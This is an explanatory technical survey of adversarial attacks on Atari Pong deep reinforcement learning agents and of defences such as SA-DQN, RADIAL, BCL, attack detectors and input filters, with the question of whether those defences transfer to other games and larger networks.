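# Whether adversarial defences tested on Atari Pong transfer to other environments and larger policies

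## What is a defended Pong agent, and what would it mean for its defence to transfer?

In reinforcement learning, an adversarial defence is a training method meant to keep a program acting well when someone tampers slightly with its inputs. Researchers test many of these defences on Atari 2600 video games, and Pong, a two-paddle table-tennis game, is one of the most common choices. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give self-driving cars and robotics as the reason for such work, but run their experiments on video games and simulated robots. Nobody needs to protect a Pong player for its own sake, so the value of a good Pong result depends on how well the defence also works on other tasks or with larger neural networks.

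### How a network plays Pong

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, here the game, and receives a numerical reward and a new observation. Over many rounds, it shifts towards actions that bring more total reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to turn an observation into an action. In the work discussed here, a neural network computes that rule. The network is essentially a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights.

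According to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, which documents the standard research version of the game, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. The agent has six actions: moving up, moving down or staying put, each with or without the fire button. A side scores when the ball gets past the other paddle, and play ends when one side reaches 21. The reward for a whole game is the agent's score minus the computer's. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a 21–6 loss, which counts as −15. Rewards range from −21 to 21, and a reward of 21 means the agent won without conceding a point.

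Most Pong defences build on the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their program turns each colour frame grey, shrinks and crops it to 84 × 84 pixels, and stacks the last four frames, because a single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is going. The stack holds 28,224 brightness values, which later papers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. Strictly, the stack is an observation, while the state is the full situation inside the console. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) keep the two apart in their survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, but most papers on Pong write s for both.

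A DQN has one output per action. Each output estimates a Q-value, the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. Training rests on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which holds on average for correct Q-values:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later reward count for slightly less. When the two sides differ for a remembered move, training adjusts the weights to bring the left side closer to the right. During play, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Mnih and colleagues' DQN averaged 20 on Pong, compared with −20.4 for random play and −3 for an expert human.

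### The attack

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models the attack as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent in an environment, in which the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the action. The state-adversarial version adds an attacker who can alter the agent's observations of the state.

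1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The attacker picks a perturbation δ, with every entry between −ε and ε, and shows the agent s + δ.
3. The agent chooses its action from s + δ.
4. The environment pays the reward and moves on from s.

The attack changes the picture the agent sees but not the ball's position, so all the damage comes from the agent choosing bad actions. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* that the attacker knows the true state, and in the strongest attacks the agent's Q-function as well, while the agent sees only the altered picture. This threat model excludes changes to the picture larger than ε, changes to the game's physics, and opponents who beat the agent by their moves alone.

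Any fixed policy has a strongest attacker, and its expected return against that attacker can in principle be calculated, but a best defended policy may not exist. Zhang and colleagues show this with a toy environment of three states and two actions, in which the attacker can show the agent any state in place of any other. The best ordinary policy has an expected return of 100 from every state, which the attacker reduces to 0. A policy that picks its action by coin toss, whatever it observes, gets 50 with or without the attacker. Always taking the first action gets 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third. No policy does best under attack from every state, so a defence has to accept worse results in some situations to do better in others, and often has to give up some nominal reward (the score with nobody attacking) for safety.

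On Atari the usual budget is ε = 1/255, the smallest change in a pixel's brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image can store. Huang, Papernot and colleagues found that even ε = 0.001, about a quarter of that, often cut an agent's score by half or more (*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, 2017). Saving the picture as an 8-bit image would erase a change that small, so the attacker must be able to alter the numbers after the program has read the screen.

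### FGSM and PGD

An invisible change to the input could make an agent lose a game because tiny changes to many pixels add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, show this with an output that is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. An attacker who raises every input with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, shifts the sum by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only ε. For a Pong stack at ε = 1/255, the shift is about 111·m, as much as turning 111 average pixels from black to white. A neural network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the common designs behave enough like one for the argument to carry over.

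The attacker still has to find out which way to push each pixel. The gradient of the network gives the answer, because it measures how fast a chosen loss J rises as each input rises. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, keeps only the sign of each entry and spends the full budget in that direction:

s̃ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛ J(θ, s, a*))

In this formula, s̃ is the perturbed picture, θ is the network's weights, and a* is the action the agent would take on the clean picture. J is large when the network gives a* a low probability. A DQN needs an adjustment because its choice of the top action stays constant except where it switches from one action to another, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore convert the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function (the exponential of each value, divided by the sum of all the exponentials) and set J = −log p(a*).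 They use these probabilities only to compute the attack, and the agent still chooses the action with the highest Q-value.

As an example, suppose the picture has three pixels, s = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the network has two actions, with Q(up) = 2s₁ + s₃ and Q(down) = 3s₂. On the clean picture, Q(up) = 1.2 and Q(down) = 0.9, so the agent moves up. The softmax gives "up" a probability of 0.57, and the gradient of J is about (−0.85, 1.28, −0.43), with signs (−, +, −). With ε = 0.1, which is far more than 1/255 but easier to read, FGSM changes the picture to (0.4, 0.4, 0.1). Now Q(up) = 0.9 and Q(down) = 1.2, so the agent moves down.

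Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes K smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use against DQNs, the attack starts from x₀ = s and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (ε/K) · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, a*))

for k = 0 to K − 1. Since K steps of size ε/K add up to at most ε, the result stays within the budget. On the three-pixel example PGD ends exactly where FGSM does, because the signs never change along the way. In a real network they can, and then the extra steps help the attacker. The method comes from image classification, where *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used it for adversarial training, that is, training on the perturbed inputs. Both attacks push the agent away from its preferred action without looking for the most harmful alternative, so a score under PGD is a score against PGD, and a better attacker may force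 it lower.

The direction of the push matters much more than its size. Of the eight ways to move all three toy pixels by 0.1, only two change the agent's choice, and random pushes mostly cancel out over thousands of pixels. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the same comparison on the real game, for an agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C that learns its policy directly. At ε = 0.008, about two brightness steps, random noise left the score at 21, while FGSM lowered it to −21.

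Undefended DQNs fare no better. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one scored 21 on clean frames and −21 under ten-step PGD at ε = 1/255, with no variation over fifty games. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how the agent loses a point when it acts as if the ball were lower than it is, puts its paddle too low, and misses.

A defended Pong agent is one that was trained with some measure against these perturbations and keeps most of its score under them. Zhang and colleagues' version, SA-DQN (state-adversarial DQN), still scored 21 under the attack that reduced the undefended agent's score to −21. But whether an agent counts as defended depends on how large the perturbations are. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) reports that SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN (Oikarinen and colleagues' defence)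 and an undefended DQN all scored −21 under 30-step PGD at ε = 10/255.

Two Pong scores at the same ε can also come from different tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained their agents on single frames. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which presents an earlier defence called RS-DQN, applies its attacks to stacks of four, so the attacker can alter four times as many frames. One early attack paper, *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), used a Python clone of Pong with three actions instead of the Atari game.

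### What could transfer

Someone who asks whether a Pong defence transfers may have any of four things in mind.

The loosest kind of transfer is transfer of the method, in which the same defence also protects an agent trained from scratch in a new setting. Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL this way by training separate agents with it on Atari games, on MuJoCo (a physics simulator in which the agent moves a jointed body) and on ProcGen (video games that generate new levels), without reusing trained agents across them.

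Transfer of the settings is a stricter standard. It means the defence works in the new environment without anyone retuning its hyperparameters, the numbers a researcher fixes before training starts. Ordinary DQN training comes close. Mnih and colleagues used one set of values for seven games, except that in Space Invaders the agent had to act on every third frame because acting on every fourth made the lasers invisible. SA-DQN comes fairly close too. Zhang and colleagues chose the weight of the defence from three candidate values for its four Atari games. On RoadRunner they also updated the target network, a slow-moving copy that supplies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, sixteen times less often. On BankHeist they lowered the learning rate for both the defended and undefended agents.

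Choosing a defence by its Pong score relies on the ranking of defences transferring, meaning that the best defence on Pong is also the best elsewhere, which may not be true. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, SA-DQN beats RS-DQN on Pong under attack, 21 to 18.13, but on Freeway, a game about crossing a road, RS-DQN scores 32.53 and the better of two SA-DQN versions scores 30.0. The RS-DQN figures come from a weaker, four-step attack, so the reversal is only suggestive.

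In the strictest sense, a defence transfers if a network made robust on Pong stays robust in another environment without retraining. One obstacle is that the networks' output layers may not match. The console has 18 possible joystick actions, but the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page explains that each game by default uses only those that have an effect. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* lists six for Pong and four for Breakout, a brick-breaking game. Every network could be given all 18 outputs, but their values would still be wrong in another game, because a Pong Q-value estimates points won and lost in rallies, not bricks broken. The scale of reward also differs. Mnih and colleagues converted every reward to +1, 0 or −1 during training, which changes nothing in Pong, where each point is already worth one, but in other games removes the difference between a small gain and a large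 one. Finally, the defence was trained to keep the agent's choice stable around Pong frames, and the frames of another game look nothing like them. For these reasons, most of the published evidence concerns the transfer of methods and settings rather than trained networks.

Attacks can also transfer between agents, but this does not show whether a defence would work in a second game. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on one network often harm another that learned the same game separately. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this to attack Pong agents without access to their weights.

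Moving away from Pong can change the environment, the type of observation and the size of the network, and experiments seldom change only one of these. When Zhang and colleagues went from Pong to Hopper, a one-legged MuJoCo robot, the input changed from a picture to 11 numbers. The budget, ε, changed from 1/255 of the brightness range to 0.075 on a normalised scale, so the two values are not comparable. The network also shrank, from three convolutional layers (which scan a picture for local patterns) followed by layers of 512 units, to two hidden layers of 64 units. If a defence failed after such a move, we could not tell from the result alone which change was responsible. Success would be evidence that the defence works in a new environment and with a new kind of observation, but not that it works for larger policies, since the network became smaller.

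## How do the defences tested on Pong work?

The most direct way to defend a Pong agent is to keep training it under attack. Kos and Song (2017) did this in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* with an agent trained by A3C, a standard algorithm that learns the policy directly. Later defences either changed what the network is trained to do, or left the network unchanged and tried to detect or clean the altered frames during play.

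### Retraining on attacked frames

Kos and Song first trained their agent on the ordinary game until it reached the best possible score. They then trained it further while altering every frame, with random noise in some runs and FGSM at ε = 0.001 or 0.005 in others. Once it was playing well again, they froze its weights and tested it against FGSM at ε = 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, a range of roughly a quarter of a brightness step to two and a half steps.

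The retrained agent could withstand FGSM if the noise or perturbations used in retraining were strong enough. It also withstood perturbations much larger or smaller than those it had trained on. Retraining on FGSM perturbations seemed to work better than retraining on noise. Kos and Song call these results preliminary and warn that the agent may still be vulnerable to other attacks, such as those that search for a harmful perturbation by repeated optimisation.

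One of their own experiments is a reason to take this warning seriously. They altered a single frame by varying amounts in two directions, one given by FGSM and the other random, and mapped which action the network chose. The map was a patchwork of different actions, and retraining seemed to break it into even smaller patches. If the network had learned to ignore small changes, it should have chosen the same action throughout a large area around the original frame. A single frame is weak evidence, but it suggests that the agent had learned to cope with FGSM and not with small perturbations in general.

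Optimisation attacks are slow, which made them hard to use against an agent in play. Kos and Song took some comfort from this, but it is less reassuring now that an attacker can do the slow work beforehand. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that computes one "universal" perturbation before the game and adds it to each frame. Adding it takes about 0.027 milliseconds, far less than the 17 milliseconds between frames at 60 frames a second.

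Retraining did much worse with a DQN. Zhang and colleagues trained one on Pong with attacks on half of its frames. It scored 10.1 without an attack and −21 under ten-step PGD, so retraining halved its normal score and gave it no protection. Either the algorithm or the stronger attack could explain the difference from Kos and Song's result. Huang and colleagues had already found A3C policies harder to attack than DQNs. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, an undefended A3C agent still scored 21 on Pong under PGD at ε = 3/255. They suggest this is because its network had max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, and because A3C training involves more randomness, which teaches the agent to recover from odd moves.

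### Pong alone, or Pong and three other games

Kos and Song's retraining is one of the few defences with results on Pong alone. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper mainly about a new attack, also tests two input filters only on Pong.

The best-known training methods, SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and BCL, all have results on the same four Atari games: Pong, Freeway, BankHeist (robbing banks in a maze while avoiding the police) and RoadRunner (a bird fleeing along a road). So does the older RS-DQN, which trains a second network to copy the first one's choices robustly. Using the same games makes the methods easy to compare, but the games are not necessarily a fair sample. Oikarinen and colleagues, who used the four to match earlier work, think earlier researchers probably chose them because they are easy for agents that learn Q-values.

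### SA-DQN: keeping the best action on top

SA-DQN does not feed the agent attacked frames and hope that it adapts. It adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a small perturbation could make some other action look better than the agent's first choice. For a state s with top action a*, the penalty is

max{ max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

The inner maximum runs over every picture ŝ within ε of s and every action a other than a*. It measures how far any other action can score above a* under the worst perturbation. An attacker can change the agent's move if this number is positive, but not if it is negative. The small positive constant c sets a floor, so the penalty stops decreasing once a* leads by at least c in the worst case.

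Training then runs as follows.

1. The agent plays, mostly taking its top action and sometimes a random one, and stores what happened in a memory of 200,000 moves.
2. The training program draws 32 of these moves and finds the agent's top action for each unaltered picture.
3. It computes the ordinary DQN loss from the Bellman equation.
4. It estimates the worst perturbation for each picture and computes the penalty.
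5. It adjusts the weights to reduce the ordinary loss plus κ times the penalty, where κ is a small number such as 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues introduce the penalty gradually. They train the agent for six million steps and apply no penalty for the first 1.5 million, so that it can learn the game. Over the next four million steps, they raise ε from zero to 1/255, and they keep it there for the last half million.

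The idea rests on a theorem about how much an attacker can take from any policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss in value is at most α times the largest change that a perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities, where

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max

and R_max is the largest reward in one step. A DQN always takes its top action, so the change in probabilities is 0 if that action stays the same and 1 if it switches. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, as in Pong, α comes to 19,802. But no position in Pong can be worth more than 100 or less than −100 when rewards are discounted at that rate. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent loses nothing if no action can ever change, and guarantees nothing useful if even one can. It is a good motivation for keeping actions fixed, but not a promise that an agent with a few weak spots will do nearly as well as one with none.

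The fourth step is the difficult one, because nobody can check every possible picture. One version of SA-DQN runs PGD and uses the worst perturbation it finds, which may not be the worst there is. The other calculates an upper limit on how far any rival action can get ahead, so it may overstate the danger but never understates it. Both versions scored 21 on Pong under attack. Zhang and colleagues also tried to certify each frame of the test games, which means proving that no perturbation within ε would change the agent's action. They could certify every frame for the version trained with upper limits, but none for the version trained with PGD.

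SA-DQN requires choosing the perturbation budget ε before training. Oikarinen and colleagues found that an SA-DQN agent trained for 1/255 still scored 21 at 3/255, but −19.75 at 5/255. Tekgul and colleagues found that universal perturbations at ε = 0.05, about 13/255, also destroyed the Pong performance of agents trained with this penalty. Someone defending a Pong agent can choose the budget, but nobody may know how large the error or tampering will be for a camera or a distance sensor.

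### How to bound a network's outputs

Several of these defences require the range within which each Q-value must stay when every pixel may change by up to ε. The method that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts with each pixel's range, from its value minus ε to its value plus ε. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, IBP takes the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. It does the opposite to find the highest. Most networks then replace negative numbers with zero, so IBP does the same to both ends of the range. It repeats this for each layer until it reaches the outputs.

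The true Q-values always stay within the ranges that IBP produces, but the ranges can be much too wide because IBP doesn't account for the outputs depending on the same pixels. Suppose that Q(up) = 10x + 0.5 and Q(down) = 10x, where x is a single pixel that the attacker can move between 0.4 and 0.6. Moving up is always better by 0.5. But IBP gives a range of 4.5 to 6.5 for up and 4 to 6 for down. The ranges overlap, so it looks as if an attacker could reverse the choice, even though this is impossible.

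Zhang and colleagues considered plain IBP too inaccurate and found that it can make training unstable and hard to tune. They got tighter bounds by combining IBP with a second pass backwards through the network. Training took about 50 hours on one graphics card with this method, 40 hours with PGD, and 15 hours for an undefended DQN.

Bounds can also protect an agent without special training. CARRL calculates them during play and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

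### RADIAL: penalising the overlaps that matter

RADIAL, by Oikarinen and colleagues, uses plain IBP despite these problems. Its training loss is a weighted average of two parts:

L = κ · L_nom + (1 − κ) · L_adv

L_nom is the learning algorithm's ordinary loss, and L_adv is a penalty for vulnerability to attack. Here κ weights the ordinary loss, and RADIAL-DQN uses κ = 0.8. In SA-DQN, κ multiplies the penalty instead.

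Oikarinen and colleagues tried two forms of L_adv. One is an upper limit on what the ordinary loss could become under attack. The other, which worked better for DQNs, looks at how the ranges of the Q-values overlap. For the action a that the agent took and each alternative y, it multiplies two quantities:

- the gap, max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)), which is how much worse the alternative is on the unaltered picture;
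- the overlap, max(0, upper bound of Q(s, y) − lower bound of Q(s, a) + η), where the margin η is half the gap.

L_adv is the sum of these products over all the alternatives, averaged over the sampled moves.

In one example state, Q(up) is 2.0, with bounds of 1.7 and 2.3, and Q(down) is 1.0, with bounds of 0.6 and 1.9. The agent moves up because that action has the higher Q-value. The gap between the two Q-values is 1.0, and the margin is half the gap, or 0.5. The overlap is therefore 1.9 − 1.7 + 0.5 = 0.7, and the penalty is the gap times the overlap, 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.7. With κ = 0.8, the penalty has a weight of 0.2, so it adds 0.14 to the total loss.

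For the same bounds, SA-DQN's penalty would be 1.9 − 1.7 = 0.2 before multiplying by κ. Its own bounds are tighter and might give a lower number, since they limit the difference between the two Q-values directly. SA-DQN stops lowering the upper bound for down once it falls just below 1.7, the lower bound for up. RADIAL requires a margin of half the gap, so it keeps lowering that bound to 1.2.

Now suppose the two moves are almost equally good, with Q(down) = 1.9 and bounds of 1.6 and 2.2. An attacker could easily make the agent move down, but the agent would lose almost nothing. The gap is 0.1, the margin is 0.05 and the overlap is 0.55, so RADIAL's penalty falls to 0.055. SA-DQN's penalty rises to 0.5.

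| State | Q(up) and bounds | Q(down) and bounds | SA-DQN penalty | RADIAL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up is clearly better | 2.0 (1.7 to 2.3) | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.9) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Nearly equal | 2.0 (1.7 to 2.3) | 1.9 (1.6 to 2.2) | 0.5 | 0.055 |

SA-DQN mainly penalises the possibility that the action changes, whereas RADIAL mainly penalises changes to a worse action. Kos and Song checked Pong's six actions by hand and found that they have only three different effects, because pressing fire doesn't affect the paddle. SA-DQN still penalises a switch from "up" to "up with fire", so the network has to learn a preference between two identical moves. This did no visible harm on Pong, where SA-DQN scored 21, but it could waste effort in a game where many actions are about equally good.

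RADIAL treats the gap as a fixed number when it adjusts the weights. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the gap until all actions look equally good, which would ruin the agent's play.

The formulas also suggest that RADIAL's settings should work better than SA-DQN's when the scale of rewards changes. If every Q-value became ten times larger, RADIAL's penalty would grow a hundredfold, because it multiplies one difference in Q-values by another. The ordinary loss is a squared error, so it would grow by the same factor and the balance between the two would not change. SA-DQN's penalty would grow only tenfold, while its ordinary loss could grow by much more. Moving SA-DQN to a game with larger Q-values may therefore require a higher κ to get the same protection.

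RADIAL also trains faster than SA-DQN. It took 17 hours, including the ordinary training that comes first, while SA-DQN took 35 on the same hardware. But RADIAL relies on loose bounds, so when IBP shows an overlap that no real perturbation could produce, RADIAL still trains the network to remove it. The ranges get wider as ε grows, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* argues that this limits RADIAL to fairly small perturbations.

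Neither penalty works for an agent that can choose any steering angle or any force on a joint, because both compare the best action with a short list of alternatives. Zhang et al. and Oikarinen et al. had to derive other losses for these continuous actions. When they report that "the same method" works on a simulated robot, they mean the same general idea with a different formula.

### BCL: raising the budget in steps

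SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN train agents to withstand perturbations of 1/255. Bootstrapped Opportunistic Adversarial Curriculum Learning (BCL) trains them to withstand much larger perturbations by starting with an agent that can already handle small ones and making the task harder in stages.

1. Start with a RADIAL-DQN agent, which already withstands perturbations of 3/255, and draw up a list of budgets that rises in steps of 1/255.
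2. Make several separate training runs at the next budget, each starting from the best network so far and lasting 4.5 million frames.
3. Give each resulting network a score: its nominal reward plus the average of its rewards under attack at the current budget and the previous one.
4. Keep the network with the highest score and discard the others.
5. Test that network at larger budgets. If its rewards stay above a preset threshold at some of them, skip those and go to the first one it fails.

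The runs are repeated because two reinforcement learning runs with the same settings can end very differently, and a bad network at one stage would be the starting point for every later stage. The score includes nominal reward because networks that play well without an attack were also more stable in later training.

BCL can use RADIAL's penalty at each stage or train on perturbed pictures. In the second case, it generates them with a more harmful attack than ordinary FGSM, looking for the perturbation δ that minimises

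Σ p(a | s + δ) · Q_target(s, a)

Here p(a | s + δ) is the softmax probability of each action given the perturbed image, and Q_target is the slowly updated target network's value for that action given the original image. The sum is the expected value of the agent's action under attack. BCL takes a single gradient step from a random starting point to reduce this sum, and stores the perturbation with the transition for reuse.

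On Pong, training at a single fixed ε gave a score of 9.9 under attack at 10/255. A plain curriculum, with one run per stage and no skipping, gave 20.4 at 10/255 but −21 at 20/255. BCL with perturbed pictures scored 21 at 25/255. We can't tell from these scores how much the repeated runs contributed, because the plain curriculum started from an undefended DQN and BCL started from a RADIAL agent.

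A better comparison in the same paper is between two curricula that both started from RADIAL-DQN and used RADIAL's penalty. One allowed a single run per stage and the other up to three. At 10/255 the first scored −20.6 and the second 21, so the extra runs probably do matter. However, the second network's gradients were close to zero almost everywhere. This is a sign of obfuscated gradients, where gradient attacks fail because they have no direction to follow, although harmful perturbations may exist. BCL also could not improve the network further by training on perturbed pictures, because it needs the gradient to make them.

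BCL's curriculum of attacks helps only if the attack used in training keeps finding harmful perturbations. Of BCL's assumptions, this is the most likely to fail outside Pong. On Jumper, a ProcGen game, the one-step attack did not work well enough, so BCL had to use ten-step PGD. Each run then took 34 hours, compared with 10 hours for a run with the one-step attack on FruitBot, another ProcGen game.

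The amount of training may also be an obstacle. The version of BCL without skipping needed 66 training phases on Pong, which is consistent with three phases at each of the 22 budgets from 4/255 to 25/255. At 4.5 million frames per phase, that is almost 300 million frames, compared with 6 million for SA-DQN. Skipping cut the average number of phases to 19.3 and hardly changed the result, with the agent scoring 20.9 at 25/255. But skipping relies on reward thresholds that someone has to choose again for each game.

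### Detecting attacks during play

A detector raises an alarm when a frame looks suspicious, without changing the agent. Detection alone does not win the game, because something else has to decide what the agent does after an alarm.

Tekgul and colleagues propose a detector called AD³ ("action distribution divergence detector") and report that it detects all known perturbations against these agents, including their own universal ones. They tested their attacks on Pong, Freeway and Breakout. AD³ looks for changes in the pattern of the agent's actions rather than noise in the picture, so it needs the agent to have a regular pattern. This requirement is easy to meet in Pong because rallies are repetitive, but an agent that faces new situations may change its behaviour for good reasons.

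They also tested an older defence, Visual Foresight, which predicts the current frame from earlier ones so that the agent can use the prediction when the real frame has been altered. It could restore an agent's performance under earlier attacks but not under universal perturbations, probably because a universal perturbation puts the same pattern in every frame, including the ones used for the prediction. The method also relies on frames being predictable. Pong frames are much easier to predict than the view from a moving car because only the ball, the paddles and the score change.

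*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tests two detectors from image classification on Pong, Seaquest and Qbert. EPS-AD measures how much an image differs from natural ones, and LR (layer regression) uses the fact that attacks disturb some layers of a network more than others. On Pong, they caught 83% and 77% of the frames altered by FGSM, but only 45% and 35% of those altered by AAT, the paper's own attack. AAT uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to choose each perturbation based on earlier ones. The detection rate counts only attacked frames and ignores false alarms, so a detector that flagged every frame would score 100%.

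### Cleaning the frames

An input filter is designed to remove the perturbation before the picture reaches the agent. The same 2026 paper tests two filters on Pong. Median filtering replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, which removes isolated specks. MimicDiffusion rebuilds the whole picture with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images step by step. The rebuilt picture should keep the ball and paddles but not the attacker's changes.

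The table gives average Pong scores for a DQN with each defence. Two rows are for an undefended agent, one with an attacker who has its weights and one with an attacker who has to use a substitute network.

| Defence | No attack | FGSM | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, attacker has the weights | 19.83 | −20.31 | −20.96 |
| None, attacker uses a substitute | 19.83 | 18.38 | −18.34 |
| Adversarial training | 17.88 | 16.08 | −10.21 |
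| SA penalty | 18.88 | 17.38 | −8.21 |
| Median filter | 18.18 | 17.65 | 2.97 |
| MimicDiffusion | 19.48 | 18.74 | 5.43 |

Both filters did better against AAT than the two training methods, and MimicDiffusion barely lowered the agent's score when there was no attack. The FGSM results are harder to interpret because the paper does not specify whether the attacker in its defence tests had the agent's weights or used a substitute model. Every defence in the table worked very well against FGSM if the attacker had the weights, but achieved almost nothing if the attacker used a substitute, because an undefended DQN scores 18.38 in that case. The AAT results are easier to interpret because an undefended agent loses badly in both cases.

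The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the SA penalty. The paper limits the total length of a perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) to 1.5, rather than limiting the change to each pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker could change all 28,224 values in a Pong stack by about 2.3/255 each, or turn two pixels from black to white. The SA penalty guards against tiny changes everywhere and was not designed for the second attack, whereas a median filter is very good at removing two stray white pixels.

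That strength depends on what Pong looks like. A median filter over a 3 × 3 window deletes any bright object that fills fewer than five of the nine pixels, whether it is noise or part of the game. On a plain background with large solid paddles, it can remove a lot of noise without hurting play much, and the DQN with the filter still scored 18.18 without an attack. In a game where the agent has to dodge bullets one pixel wide, the same filter would erase the bullets. A diffusion model can only restore the kinds of pictures it has learned. Pong frames vary very little, and a game with scrolling scenery or new levels would give the model far more to learn and more ways to add objects that were not there.

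## How far can a Pong score be trusted as a measure of robustness?

A robustness test should ideally measure the reward an agent would still get against the most damaging attacker that the budget allows. Oikarinen and colleagues call this the worst-case reward and give two reasons why nobody can calculate it in practice. Finding the worst perturbation of each picture is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the network grows. The number of possible games also multiplies with every move. If an attacker could choose between two moves at each of 100 frames, there would be about 10³⁰ sequences to check. Researchers therefore report substitutes, some higher than the worst-case reward and some lower.

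### Measures of robustness

The most common substitute for the worst-case reward is the reward under a particular attack, such as ten-step PGD. This is an upper limit on the worst-case reward, so a low score shows that a policy is not robust, but a policy with a high score may still fail under a stronger attack.

Another measure is the share of certified actions, which is 100% for SA-DQN on Pong at ε = 1/255, so no attacker with that budget can stop the agent from scoring 21 in the test games. A share below 100% is much harder to interpret. RADIAL-DQN's is 89.4%, and the remaining frames could include some where the bounds are too loose to prove anything, some where the attacker can only swap "up" for "up with fire", and some where a wrong move loses the point. A high share at 1/255 also does not predict robustness at larger budgets. Under ten-step PGD at 5/255, SA-DQN loses heavily while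 RADIAL-DQN still scores 21.

Oikarinen and colleagues propose a third measure, the Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC). It estimates the worst-case reward by playing the game once with the agent's worst plausible moves.

1. Calculate the range of each action's Q-value when every pixel may change by up to ε.
2. Find the highest lower bound among the actions. Any action whose upper bound is at least that high goes on a list of moves that an attacker may be able to cause.
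3. From this list, take the action with the lowest Q-value on the unaltered picture.
4. Add the reward to the total, move to the next state and repeat until the game ends.

Suppose moving up has a Q-value of 2.0 (range 1.7 to 2.3), staying put has 1.8 (1.5 to 2.1), and moving down has 1.0 (0.6 to 1.6). The highest lower bound is 1.7. The upper bound for moving down is only 1.6, so the list contains just moving up and staying put. GWC makes the agent stay put, which has the lower Q-value of the two.

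GWC may be too high because it always takes the move that looks worst now, and so can miss a mild mistake that leads to a disaster later. It may also be too low because loose bounds can put moves on the list that no real perturbation could cause. A slower version, the Absolute Worst-Case Reward, tries every sequence of listed moves. If neither the game nor the agent involves chance, the result is a true lower limit, but the calculation is feasible only for very short games. Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two on a small task in Freeway, where the agent had to earn its first reward within 80 frames. The measures agreed completely at three of the five budgets tested. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes and GWC was too high in the other three. This is encouraging, but 80 frames leave little time for the delayed effects of a mistake to appear.

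### Guarantees from random noise

A certified lower bound on reward is a value that an agent's average reward provably cannot fall below. Several methods produce such a bound by adding random noise to everything the agent sees. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) review the main methods in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*.

The noise limits what an attacker can achieve. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, an attack of length ε only moves the centre of the bell curve from which the agent's observation comes. The old and new curves overlap, and the share that does not overlap is at most

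t = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Whatever the agent does with its observation, the attack cannot change the probability of any outcome by more than t. For example, take an agent that always scores 21 on Pong with the noise switched on. If ε equals σ, then t is 0.38. At worst, the attack turns 38% of the games from 21–0 wins into 21–0 losses, so the average stays above 21 − 42 × 0.38, or about 5.

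Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) developed this approach in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Unlike an attacker of a single image, an attacker in a game can see what happens before deciding how much of the budget to use. The researchers proved that this advantage is limited, because no such attacker is stronger than one who uses the whole budget on the first observation.

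*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) can also certify single actions. It averages each Q-value over many noisy copies of the picture, which keeps the average from changing abruptly. It then uses the gap between the best and second-best actions to calculate how large a perturbation must be to reverse their order. It bounds total reward either by sampling many noisy games or, more tightly, by searching through the action changes that an attacker could cause.

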